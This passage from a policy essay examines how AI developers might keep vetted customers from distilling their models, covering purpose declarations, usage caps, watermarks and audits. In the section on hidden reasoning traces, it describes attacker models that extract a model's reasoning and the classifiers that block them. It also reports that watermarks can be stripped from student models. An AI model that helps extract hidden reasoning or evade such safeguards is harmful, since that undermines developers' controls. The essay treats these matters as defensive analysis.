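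| OpenAI, Daybreak | The defensive work the applicant wants to do, and the workspace it will use | The customer's own staff | A hardware security key for individuals; separate rules for organisations |
| OpenAI, biology | A research purpose that fits the institution's mission | Users the applicant has authority to represent | Misconduct reporting, insider-risk controls, a named person who oversees access |
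| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind (a model for the life sciences) | Legitimate research with a clear public benefit | Staff with a defined, approved need | Similar controls, plus prompt removal of access that people no longer need |

For its higher tiers, Anthropic asks customers for evidence as well as a description of their intended use. According to its applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months.

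A vetted security firm needs separate approval for each service or product it provides to clients. In a managed service, the firm's staff run Claude and review the results, and the client never sees the model's raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves. These rules prohibit the firm from reselling its access, but it still has the raw output on its own computers.

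On the form it was using for its cyber programme in August 2026, OpenAI asks applicants how they intend to use their access. The customer warrants that its answers are true and promises to report any material change. The customer's staff may use the programme only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. In its later overview of Daybreak, OpenAI lists intended use among the factors it weighs, alongside identity, risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that collecting this information will not prevent all misuse.

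OpenAI's biology terms tie access most closely to a stated purpose. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers to the research activities in their approved application and requires them to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI also asks applicants for evidence of good governance and has them certify their answers (*Request access*).

GPT-Rosalind has two tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that Discovery, the tier for everyday scientific work, has stricter monitoring than Research, the tier with the newest model. This makes sense if the main worry is biological misuse, because Research customers go through an additional review. A developer worried about copying would probably monitor Research more strictly, since rivals would most want to copy the newest model.

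The published guides and terms for these programmes cover forbidden cyberattacks at length but do not mention model training. The application portals may ask further questions once an applicant signs in.

Anthropic's general contract prohibits commercial customers, including vetted banks, from using its services to train competing AI models. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train tools that classify, summarise or search text, but not general chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The small model that the insurer trained to sort claims letters therefore seems to be permitted.

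However, the same page also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models". Read literally, that rule also covers the insurer, because its small model learned to reproduce the labels the large one gave each letter. If a form asked whether the insurer planned any prohibited training, an honest employee might not know how to answer.

### When a false answer costs nothing

If the form did ask whether the applicant would train a competing model on the replies, a bank that only wants to fix its software would answer no, and so would a rival lab's shell company. The developer couldn't tell them apart by their answers. A declaration separates honest applicants from dishonest ones only if the dishonest ones stand to lose more by lying than they gain.

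The expected cost of lying is p × L, where p is the probability that the developer discovers the lie and L is what the liar then loses. Lying is profitable on average whenever the gain exceeds this cost. Suppose the replies are worth $5 million more to a rival lab than it pays for them. With a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the lab would need to have more than $500 million at stake for lying to be unprofitable on average. With a 20 per cent chance, it would need more than $25 million at stake.

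The declaration works least well on the applicants a developer most wants to keep out, because they have little to lose. A large bank may well have $25 million at stake in lost business, legal costs and lost access to a tool its staff rely on, while a shell company can lose only its registration fee and whatever is left in its account.

Anthropic seems to have accepted some of this argument when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. In the system card, a document on the model's abilities and safeguards, it announced that Claude would give less effective help with building frontier language models. A written promise does little to restrain the actors most willing to break it. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the explanation that using Claude to develop competing models already broke the terms, but that enforcing the rule through safeguards "avoids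 accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Asking for evidence makes lying harder. A shell company founded last month cannot produce a year-old registration, and hiring certified testers costs money. But this evidence shows that the applicant does security work, not whether it trains models. A genuine testing firm could meet every requirement and still sell the model replies it has saved to a lab. It is hard to think of a document that would prove a company does not train models on what it receives.

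### Banks, exporters and DNA suppliers

Other industries have faced the same difficulty for decades, and they do not rely on the customer's word alone.

The US Treasury's 2016 customer due diligence rule requires a bank to understand the nature and purpose of a customer relationship well enough to build a risk profile. The bank must then monitor the account for suspicious transactions and update the profile when the risk calls for it. This can work even if the customer lies about how it will use the account. If a restaurant says it expects to deposit $20,000 in cash a month and suddenly deposits $2 million, the bank should ask where the money came from.

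The monitoring can fail badly, as it did at TD Bank, which pleaded guilty to US charges in October 2024. According to the US Justice Department, the bank had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside automated monitoring over more than six years, and three money-laundering networks had moved over $670 million through its accounts. TD had customer profiles, but for most transactions nobody compared them with what customers did.

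The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of laundered criminal money, and probably about 0.2 per cent. This does not measure the banks' own failure rate, since police may never pursue a payment that a bank reports. The figure is still discouraging, given that banks see every payment in and out, while an AI developer sees the model's replies but not what the customer does with them.

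American export controls put more weight on end use. An exporter applying for a licence tells the Commerce Department who will use the goods and for what, and the buyer sometimes signs a statement. The department also publishes warning signs that exporters should look for even when a sale needs no licence. One is a buyer who is reluctant to discuss the end use. Another is an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, such as sophisticated computers for a small bakery. Exporters may not avoid learning inconvenient facts and then claim ignorance.

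Officials can visit the buyer before they grant an export licence, or after delivery to check that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. Many AI chips have reached China despite the controls. In the CNAS report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would end up with servers worth about $390 million, which officials believed might contain Nvidia chips.

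Not all of these cases are failures of licensing, because many sales to South-East Asia needed no licence at the time and depended mainly on what buyers told sellers. Experts still can't agree, even to within a factor of ten, on how many chips were diverted, although chips have serial numbers and an inspector can count them. An inspector looking for copied text would have much less evidence to work with.

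Companies that make DNA to order examine both the customer and the order. In voluntary guidance from 2023, the US health department asks them to verify customers and compare every requested sequence with those that could contribute to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If an order matches, the supplier asks what it is for and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A laboratory that has passed before gets the same scrutiny if a later order matches. After shipping the DNA, the supplier keeps its records but does not normally visit the laboratory.

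Kevin Esvelt's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the suppliers' screening with the FBI's approval and reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The result suggests that a determined and knowledgeable customer could have gotten past most suppliers' screening. It does not show how often ordinary orders go wrong, because specialists designed the test to get past the screening.

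AI developers could also check each request, but this would help them less. A request to solve an integral or fix a pricing function isn't suspicious in itself, unlike an order for part of a dangerous virus. Banks face a more similar problem, because most payments look innocent and become suspicious only when they don't fit the customer.

### Comparing use with the declaration

Banks' use of customer risk profiles suggests that asking customers for a specific purpose is useful even though they can easily lie. A customer who lies must then either use the model in a way that fits the stated purpose or risk being questioned.

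A bank might declare that 40 engineers will use the model to review its payment software. At 20 exchanges each a day, they would make 16,000 in a month of 20 working days. If 5,000 requests for solutions to unrelated mathematics problems arrived in one month, the total would rise by less than a third, which could easily be normal growth. The subject of the requests would be much harder to explain. Banks employ mathematicians, so the requests might look ordinary if the bank had declared nothing, but the declaration lets a reviewer ask why a team that reviews payment software suddenly needs thousands of mathematics solutions.

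This probably works best against thieves. Someone who buys the bank's stolen key is unlikely to know what the bank declared.

*DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, an account of a panel held in early 2025 by the American AI policy group ARI, reports that Janet Egan of CNAS recommended know-your-customer methods partly because they make it easier to monitor and trace use. An identity check shows the developer whose traffic it is looking at, and a declared purpose gives it some idea of what that traffic should contain.

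The purpose a customer declares has to be narrow enough to exclude some requests. "Authorised security work" covers nearly any request about code. OpenAI's list of approved biology activities includes computational biology and the analysis of biological data, which would cover a lot of programming. A more useful declaration would be closer to "40 engineers will review our Java payment software for flaws, at about 800 exchanges a day".

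Vetted programmes are a good place to try this, because they can separate one team's work from the rest of the company's. Anthropic's API customers can switch on cyber access only in particular workspaces (separate areas within an account), and never in the default one. A reviewer would then be assessing 40 engineers who do one job instead of 10,000 staff who do hundreds. But the bank's other employees can still use Fable or Astra without declaring anything, so someone in marketing who wanted to distil either model could avoid the restricted workspace altogether.

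A careful distiller would also choose its declaration to suit the data it wanted. A company that wanted coding solutions would say it was reviewing software, and most of its requests would fit. The declaration would still make its work harder. A firm reviewing its own Java programs has no obvious need for 10,000 exercises in six other languages, so it would have to request a narrower, less useful set or invent a plausible codebase to explain the exercises. Lying would then no longer be free, though it might still cost well under $5 million.

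Having to declare their uses also burdens honest customers. A software company may start several projects a month, and if it had to report each one, its lawyers would soon write a declaration broad enough to cover them all. Some customers also have reason to be vague because they don't trust the developer with their plans. Semafor's *View*, a column from July 2026, describes companies' fear that AI labs will learn their business and then compete with them. Anthropic already sells products for law and design firms, so it competes with software companies such as Harvey and Figma. The labs say they won't take their customers' business, but a legal software company could reasonably hesitate to tell Anthropic in detail what it plans to build.

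If many honest customers give vague answers, a vague answer is no longer a warning sign. The developer could offer to have a separate team read the declarations and keep them from the people who design products, but customers would have to trust that arrangement too.

Checking traffic against a declaration also requires access to the traffic. Where customers hold their own records, the scanning software that Metz describes would have to make the comparison. It could fairly easily flag thousands of mathematics problems in a code-review workspace if Anthropic had given it the declaration.

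### Screening for conflicts of interest

A developer could ask whether the applicant, any company that controls it, or any of its clients trains AI models that compete with the developer's own. This question is about a present fact rather than the applicant's intentions. Law firms run a similar check before they accept a client, to make sure they don't already represent the other side.

Asking whether an applicant trains large models has an advantage over asking about its plans, because an investigator can check the answer before the applicant gets access. Training a large model leaves traces, such as research papers, job advertisements, released models and large orders for chips, whereas nobody can look up what a company intends to do next year. Asking this might have exposed MiniMax's shell company, if the investigation had traced the company to its real owner.

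If a conflict check were used to refuse applicants that train competing models, however, it would wrongly exclude some of the customers that a cyber programme most needs. Google and Microsoft both train competing models, and both were launch partners in Glasswing. Their software runs on so many of the world's computers that leaving its flaws undiscovered would defeat much of the programme's purpose. A company that trains a competing model also may not have distilled Claude. Martindale relays a claim in the *South China Morning Post* that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. A conflict check would flag Thinking Machines whether or not it had ever trained on Claude's replies.

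Universities and non-profit labs would also suffer. The reaction to Fable 5's limits on AI development suggests how they would respond. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Lambert, of the Olmo project, called the plan "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, also attacked it. Much of the anger was about secrecy, because Claude would have given weaker help without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic later agreed to make the limits visible, and that it estimated they affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic. That is a very small share, but those requests come mostly from people who build AI models, and a conflict check would single out the same people.

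The question about owners needs a threshold. Most large listed companies have investment funds among their shareholders, and many of those funds also own shares in AI developers, so hardly any large company would pass if every shared owner counted as a conflict. Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership sets the threshold at more than half. That is workable, but it would let through a company that a rival lab effectively controlled with a 40 per cent stake.

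Questions about a customer's own clients are even harder to answer. A consultancy may work for 300 companies and owe most of them confidentiality, so it can't simply list them. Some of those companies may train models without telling the consultancy. A rule against customers whose clients train models would also exclude a training-data vendor, even if all its work were permitted.

It would be more sensible to use the question to set conditions on access. For example, if Google's security engineers need the model, Google can keep its replies from the people who train Gemini, much as a law firm separates lawyers whose clients are in dispute. Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access already partly provide for this by letting a customer add only members of the team named in its application. Anthropic could also ask whether anyone on that team works on model training. This separation would help,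 but it would be easy to breach because an engineer could still send a file to a colleague in another department.

Conflict screening would also miss most cases in which the applicant does not train a model itself. A contractor who sells a customer's logs can truthfully say that it trains no models. So can a hospital whose API key is later stolen, or a software company that an AI lab later buys. A developer could ask customers to report changes of ownership, which OpenAI's duty to report material changes arguably already requires, but the new owner may have the archived logs by the time the customer reports the sale.

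## Limiting what a vetted customer can take away

Limits on the replies themselves would also bind the contractors and thieves that screening misses, because they don't depend on what anyone intends.

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) describes a "trusted-but-over-authorized" case, in which the requester has proved its identity and is doing legitimate work on approved machines, but isn't entitled to take away the amount or kind of information it has asked for. Das proposes that the model compute whatever it needs inside a protected system, and that a separate check approve each release of information from that system.

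The proposal is an internet draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Das is its only author, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The draft covers information richer than an ordinary answer, such as a model's internal states, its probabilities for each token, and its reasoning traces where a service exposes them. Das concedes that a customer who is allowed to collect ordinary replies can still train on them.

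### Keeping reasoning traces hidden

Developers have done the most work on hiding reasoning traces. In a long conversation, the customer's software stores an encrypted copy of the model's earlier reasoning, which the customer can't read, and sends it back with each new message. The developer also has to stop anyone from getting the model to reveal the reasoning.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) describes several protections for the reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for its reasoning while still explaining its answers. One classifier checks customers' inputs for extraction attempts, and another checks the model's outputs, including the values it passes to outside tools, for leaked reasoning. OpenAI also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone changes the earlier messages.

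To test these protections, OpenAI had six attacker models try to extract reasoning and adjust their approach according to the responses. The attackers saw only what an outside user would see. OpenAI reported average success rates for two kinds of attack:

| Reasoning the attack targets | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
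| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The model and the safeguards both changed between the two columns, so the figures don't show how much of the fall came from each. OpenAI ran the test itself, and human attackers may find approaches that its six models missed. OpenAI also gave no false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate requests the new safeguards block.

Even so, a fall in the average success rate from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent would matter. If each attempt succeeded independently at the average rate, collecting 1,000 traces of earlier reasoning would take about 500,000 attempts instead of 1,850. A verified customer such as a bank would have to make them all under its own name, while a network of fake accounts could spread them over thousands of users, so hiding traces probably works better against vetted customers than against anyone else.

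Anthropic reported a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in extracted reasoning tokens on its live service, rather than in a staged test. If a lab had been extracting 6.4 billion of these tokens, the estimated size of DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set, it would still get between 64 million and 640 million. At 10,000 tokens a trace, that is 6,400 to 64,000 traces, more than the 1,000 used in the s1 experiment. The fall would therefore do much more to stop a lab from copying a broad range of skills than from copying one.

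KultureGeek reports that Anthropic had not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold. Caution seems right, since Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers found weaknesses in earlier protections from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although the attacks stopped working after the researchers told the companies.

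Vetted customers are not exempt from Anthropic's rule against changing earlier parts of a conversation. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's help page for developers, says the rule applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, including accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. On several other models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts.

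On both of those models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use it. If a contractor sells a bank's logs, the buyer's account can't use the encrypted reasoning in them, but the buyer can still read the questions, answers and tool calls.

These protections create extra work for honest developers. Software that runs long conversations often replaces old messages with a summary to save space, which counts as a change. The model then loses its earlier reasoning and has to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. Both companies offer their own tools that shorten a conversation without this loss, so a customer can usually fix the problem by rewriting part of its software.

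OpenAI's experiment with student models gives some idea of how much hiding the exact traces limits distillation. At the largest inference budget, the student trained on exact traces scored 36.0 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and the student trained on ordinary output scored 26.2 per cent. On a second security test, they scored 38.4 and 30.6 per cent. Hiding the traces therefore lowered the student's scores by about a quarter on the first test and a fifth on the second. A verified customer would still have the ordinary output that produced the rest of the training set.

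### Quotas for an approved task

A developer could limit ordinary output by tying a customer's quota to the approved task. Most quotas restrict how fast a customer can use a model. A distiller who stays under such a limit can keep collecting output indefinitely, so a quota meant to limit copying also has to cap the total output.

Das argues for this kind of counting when deciding whether to release sensitive information. One output may reveal little, but thousands or millions can make up a training set, so each decision should take account of everything the requester has already received. Das doesn't propose this for ordinary replies, but a provider could count them the same way.

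Take the bank whose 40 engineers review payment software. At 20 exchanges each a day and 10,000 tokens an exchange, they receive 160 million tokens in a month of 20 working days. The developer might cap them at 400 million a month, which leaves plenty of room for busy periods and adds up to 4.8 billion a year. The cap would have very different effects on training sets of different sizes:

| What a distiller wants | Tokens | Use of the cap |
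|---|---|---|
| 1,000 solutions of 10,000 tokens | 10 million | 2.5% of one month |
| 10,000 solutions of 10,000 tokens | 100 million | A quarter of one month |
| The size of DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set | 6.4 billion | 16 months |
| Lambert's low estimate for the February campaigns | 150 billion | 31 years |
| Lambert's high estimate | 400 billion | 83 years |

Under the cap, one customer cannot realistically collect data on the scale of the February campaigns. The customer also cannot collect a dataset the size of R1's in the first year, even if its engineers use none of the allowance for their work. Without the cap, someone using the spare quota of the example office of 10,000 people could take 500 million tokens in a day, more than the bank's monthly allowance.

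The cap does not stop a distiller from collecting a small, well-chosen set of outputs. The bank's engineers leave 240 million tokens of their allowance unused each month, and generating 10,000 coding solutions takes only 100 million. Even if the developer cut the cap to the engineers' expected use, a distiller could still replace some of their work with its own questions. To prevent a distiller from collecting 100 million tokens, the developer would have to set the cap below what the engineers need in a single month.

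A token cap also does little to stop a distiller who uses the model as a grader, because a grade may be only a few tokens long. The developer could cap requests as well. The engineers make 16,000 requests a month, so the developer might allow 40,000. Under that cap, Zhipu's data-cleaning operation, which made 770,609 exchanges in ten days, would have taken about 19 months.

The provider would need to count tokens by organisation, across every subsidiary, access key and cloud host. Otherwise a bank with 32 subsidiaries could collect 150 billion tokens in a year while each subsidiary stayed within its own cap. Separate companies could also pool their replies, and the provider would have no reason to add their totals together. It makes sense to count only the tokens a customer can see, since customers can't train on reasoning that is hidden from them.

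Such a cap would be too low for heavy users of coding agents. If the 40 engineers used as much as the median OpenAI researcher, they would spend $96,000 a day, while the whole monthly cap is worth $8,000 at the assumed price of $20 per million output tokens. Much of that spending would go to input and hidden reasoning, which the cap needn't count, but the engineers would probably still exhaust the cap within days. The developer would have to either raise the cap so far that it no longer restricted much or turn away revenue from a customer it has no reason to suspect.

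Security work is also unpredictable. If someone discovers a serious flaw in software that the bank uses everywhere, the team may need ten times its normal allowance that week. The developer should be able to approve a larger allowance quickly if the team states a reason. It could also end the allowance when the task ends, so that a team that finished reviewing its payment software doesn't keep its full allowance for years.

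### Returning a finished result

A developer can also limit which part of the model's work the customer receives. When a coding agent runs on the bank's computers, it has to send them commands to open files and run tests, so the bank can record every step. In a hosted workspace, the agent does this on the provider's machines, and the bank gets only the corrected code and perhaps a short explanation.

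Two Anthropic arrangements already come close to this: Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, and the managed services in which a security firm's clients never see the raw output. Anthropic doesn't present either as a defence against distillation, and the security firm in a managed service still has the raw output.

If the bank's engineers received only the final 500-token correction from an average exchange of 10,000 tokens, they would get 8 million tokens a month instead of 160 million. The withheld tokens would include the searches, failed tests and second attempts that teach a student model how to find a flaw.

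The finished corrections would still be useful for training, much like the histories of bugs and repairs that AI labs already buy. After a month, the bank would have up to 16,000 pairs of bugs and fixes. A student model would learn less from these than from full transcripts, but probably enough to get better at fixing that kind of code.

Keeping results short does not stop a distiller from using a model to grade another model's work, because grading requires only a score. Restricting what a customer can ask matters more. A product that only scans code for flaws won't solve mathematics problems or mark another model's essays, whatever the user intends. This limits a distiller to one kind of skill and makes a stolen key less useful.

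The provider would have to block every other way for information to leave the workspace. Das points out that a control on one interface isn't enough if the same information can leave through another, such as diagnostics, shared memory or storage. A bank might reasonably ask for a full activity log for its auditors, and that log would contain much of the transcript the workspace was meant to withhold.

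Honest customers would lose a lot. An engineer who can't see why the model changed a line has to work it out before trusting the change, and companies couldn't build their own tools on such a narrow service. The bank would also have to let the provider's machines work on its code. Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen objected to Anthropic merely retaining their prompts, so companies with valuable code may resist this arrangement. Hosted workspaces suit a well-defined job like scanning for flaws much better than open-ended research.

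### Making replies harder to learn from

Another approach lets the customer keep the whole reply but makes it worse as training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) describe one method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. It relies on a model often having several acceptable next tokens as it writes out its reasoning, some of which teach a student model more than others.

The provider uses a small model, called a proxy, to stand in for the unknown student. It copies the proxy and shifts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a skill such as mathematics. It then compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next token. If the worsened copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would tend to make a student worse at the same skill.

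The teacher ranks tokens by roughly log *p* + λ*d*, where *p* is its own probability for the token and *d* measures how much the worsened copy prefers it. The provider chooses λ. When λ is zero, the teacher writes normally. As λ rises, the teacher picks more tokens that make a student trained on them worse, including some that make the answer itself worse.

On two sets of math problems, students trained on the altered reasoning did markedly worse than students trained on normal reasoning from an equally accurate teacher. The students came from a different model family than the proxy, which is encouraging because a provider won't know which model a distiller is training. But stronger protection made the teacher less accurate, and the provider has to run the proxy and its copy for every token.

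The experiment altered reasoning traces, which leading developers already hide. Ordinary replies leave less room for alteration, particularly in code, where changing one token can stop a program from running. The method would therefore do little to protect the corrected line of code that a bank's engineer needs. It might do more to protect the accompanying explanation, but it could also make that explanation worse.

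A provider could alter replies only for customers it suspects of distillation, which would spare most customers. The American security agencies recommended this in their September advisory, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They suggested varying responses, limiting the depth of reasoning or making the style inconsistent, and sending suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them. The agencies did not present test results for these measures.

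Secrecy helps because a distiller who knows it has been caught can switch accounts. But in the earlier example of 10,000 organisations, about 10 of the 19 that an accurate detector flagged were innocent. If one of them were a hospital, it might trust a weaker model's report that its software was safe, and it wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had already learned in June how customers react to hidden changes. Claude Fable 5 had limited its help with AI development without telling users. The limits covered pretraining, training across many machines and AI chip design. Claude would still answer, but Anthropic might weaken the reply by changing the prompt, the model's internal activations or, slightly, its weights.

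In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits affected users in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Anthropic responded to distillation attempts, as it did to dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology, by switching the user to a different model and telling them about the switch, rather than by applying the hidden limits.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the secrecy and to the unclear line between frontier development and other AI research, including safety research. It also argues that Anthropic's classifiers had a history of flagging too much, so the limits would probably affect more people than the company expected. This is a strong objection, because users who weren't notified couldn't report mistakes and help Anthropic correct its estimate.

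Anthropic made the limits visible soon afterwards, saying affected requests would now go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8. A spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune "We made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* credits Anthropic with acting quickly but says the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

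Ordinary work still triggered the visible limits. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter thought the answers were good and would not have noticed the switch without the message announcing it. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that customers can't be expected to notice a weaker model unless they are told.

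Changing a model's behaviour for some requests also makes it harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that a test of Fable 5 without its classifiers measures a model the public can't use, and that Anthropic can change the version with classifiers at any time. A bank choosing between models has the same problem. If it asks each one 5,000 difficult questions and a provider mistakes this for distillation, the results may reflect the provider's response to suspected distillation instead of the model's ability.

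### Tracing a student by its words

Watermarked replies remain useful to both the customer and a distiller, but a student trained on them can be recognised. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a green half and a red half, depending on the preceding tokens. The teacher chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A reader sees nothing unusual, but a student trained on enough of this text also learns to choose green tokens more often.

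Suppose the developer collects 10,000 tokens from a suspected student model. If the model was never trained on the watermarked text and the tokens are independent, about 5,000 should be green, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 or more would then happen by chance about three times in 100,000.

If the developer gave each customer its own watermark key, it might find out whose replies had leaked. Checking 10,000 customers' keys at this threshold would produce a false match about 30 per cent of the time, so the developer should require a higher count. A count of 5,300 is six standard deviations above the average, which makes a false match very unlikely even among 10,000 keys. But a match would identify only the account the text came from, so if a contractor had sold a hospital's logs, it would identify the hospital and not the contractor.

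In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) detected such training with high confidence when as little as 5 per cent of a student's training text was watermarked. One customer's replies could easily make up a smaller share. For example, 100 million tokens from the bank would be only 0.5 per cent of a lab's 20-billion-token fine-tuning set.

In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether watermarks survive a developer's attempts to remove them. They completely removed the inherited watermark across several pairs of teacher and student models, and with one approach the student kept what it had learned. Watermarks are therefore more likely to catch a company that carelessly trains on its saved replies than a lab that expects an investigation.

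For honest users, a light watermark does little harm to ordinary prose, where many word choices work. Code allows fewer choices, so its watermark is weaker, and a stronger preference for green tokens could introduce mistakes. Customers may also object to the loss of privacy, because anyone with the key could link a published report written with the model to the customer's account.

The developer also needs the student model's output to check it for a watermark. That output is easy to get if a lab sells the model to the public, but the developer may never see any of it if an insurer uses its copy only inside the company.

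## Contracts, audits and penalties

An insurer that uses a copied model only inside the company may never get caught. But the developer knows the insurer's real name, so if an employee talks, the developer can sue the company, cut it off and tell the press. The threat of these penalties can deter the insurer even if the identity check doesn't reveal its plans. The threat is much weaker for someone operating a thousand fake accounts.

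As with a false declaration, distilling stops paying, on average, when the probability of discovery (p) times the loss (L) exceeds the gain (G):

p × L > G

If the gain from distillation is $50 million, a firm with $500 million at stake should stop once the probability of detection exceeds 10 per cent. A shell company with $2 million at stake has no financial reason to stop, because it would lose less than it gained even if detection were certain.

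| What the customer has at stake | Detection needed to deter a $5 million gain | Detection needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Over 1% | Over 10% |
| $100 million | Over 5% | Over 50% |
| $25 million | Over 20% | No rate is enough |
| $2 million | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

A developer could increase what a small customer stands to lose by asking for a deposit or a parent-company guarantee. To deter a customer that would gain $5 million from distillation and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed $10 million, which would shut out nearly every independent researcher.

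The formula also treats a company as one person. A manager who expects a $200,000 bonus for cutting the AI bill would bear very little of a $500 million loss to the company, so the company's stake deters distillation only if the company polices its own staff. The relevant p is the customer's own estimate of the chance of being caught, so a detector that catches one distiller in five will not deter a customer who thinks it catches one in a hundred.

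### What a customer stands to lose

The quickest penalty is loss of access. In August 2025 WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", and Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken the terms by using Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

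Anthropic's action against OpenAI shows that a developer will cut off a large, correctly identified customer and say so in public. It isn't a case of a known customer being caught distilling, because Anthropic did not publicly accuse OpenAI of training on Claude's replies.

Losing Claude would hurt a bank less if Astra could do the same work. Developers could agree to refuse each other's banned customers, but competitors who jointly refuse a customer may break antitrust law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that a much narrower form of cooperation, sharing signs of fraudulent accounts, would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but that cautious lawyers will limit it until the government issues clearer guidance.

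The damages a developer could win in court depend on the contract. Business software contracts often limit damages to about a year's fees, with exceptions for some breaches. If a bank pays $2 million a year and the limit covers misuse of the replies, the bank could lose about $2 million in a lawsuit, which is no more than the shell company stands to lose. A developer that relies on deterrence should exempt model training from any such limit, or agree with the customer in advance on reasonable damages for it.

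Bad publicity would probably worry a hospital more than an AI company. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). If the industry sees distillation as common practice, exposure does an AI company little harm.

### Audits, records and contractors

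Penalties do little to deter a customer that doesn't expect to be checked. An audit clause gives the developer, or an outside firm acceptable to both sides, the right to inspect a customer's records. Software makers have long used such clauses to check that companies pay for every user. Under an AI developer's audit clause, the customer would keep a register of where it stores the developer's model's replies, who can read them, when it deletes them, and what data went into each model it trains. The auditor would pick a few of the customer's models and compare their training files with the register.

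Suppose a developer audits 5 per cent of its vetted customers each year, and an audit of a distiller uncovers the distillation 60 per cent of the time. A distiller then has a 3 per cent chance of being caught in any one year and about a 14 per cent chance over five years. The five-year risk would deter the firm with $500 million at stake from a $50 million gain, if evidence from the first year still exists in the fifth. At an assumed $50,000 per audit, the developer would spend about $500,000 a year on a programme with 200 customers, or $25 million on one with 10,000.

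The 60 per cent figure is probably optimistic. A bank that has secretly trained a model won't list it in the register, so the auditor has to find it another way, perhaps through the bank's spending on rented chips. A small model trained on 10,000 coding solutions would barely show up in those bills. Employees are a better source, because somebody has to assemble the data and run the training. BSA, a software trade association, has offered rewards of up to $1 million for reports of companies using unlicensed software, and AI developers could offer similar rewards.

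Honest customers would dislike being audited. Several large firms objected to Anthropic merely keeping their prompts, and an auditor would see far more of their business. An independent auditor who told the developer only about breaches would ease the worry about secrets, but audits would still take up staff time.

A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. A consultancy working in a bank's account has no agreement with the developer, so the developer has to require the bank to pass its duties on to the consultancy. Similarly, under European data protection law, a company that processes personal data for another must impose its own obligations on its subcontractors, and it remains liable if they fail to meet them.

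Under a similar rule, the bank would have to forbid its consultancy to keep the model's replies, and would have to pay if the consultancy sold them. This would give the bank a reason to check what the consultancy's tools record. Such a rule is probably the most useful way for a contract to address sold logs, but it gets weaker with each further subcontractor and has no effect on someone who steals the logs.

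### Proving that a customer distilled

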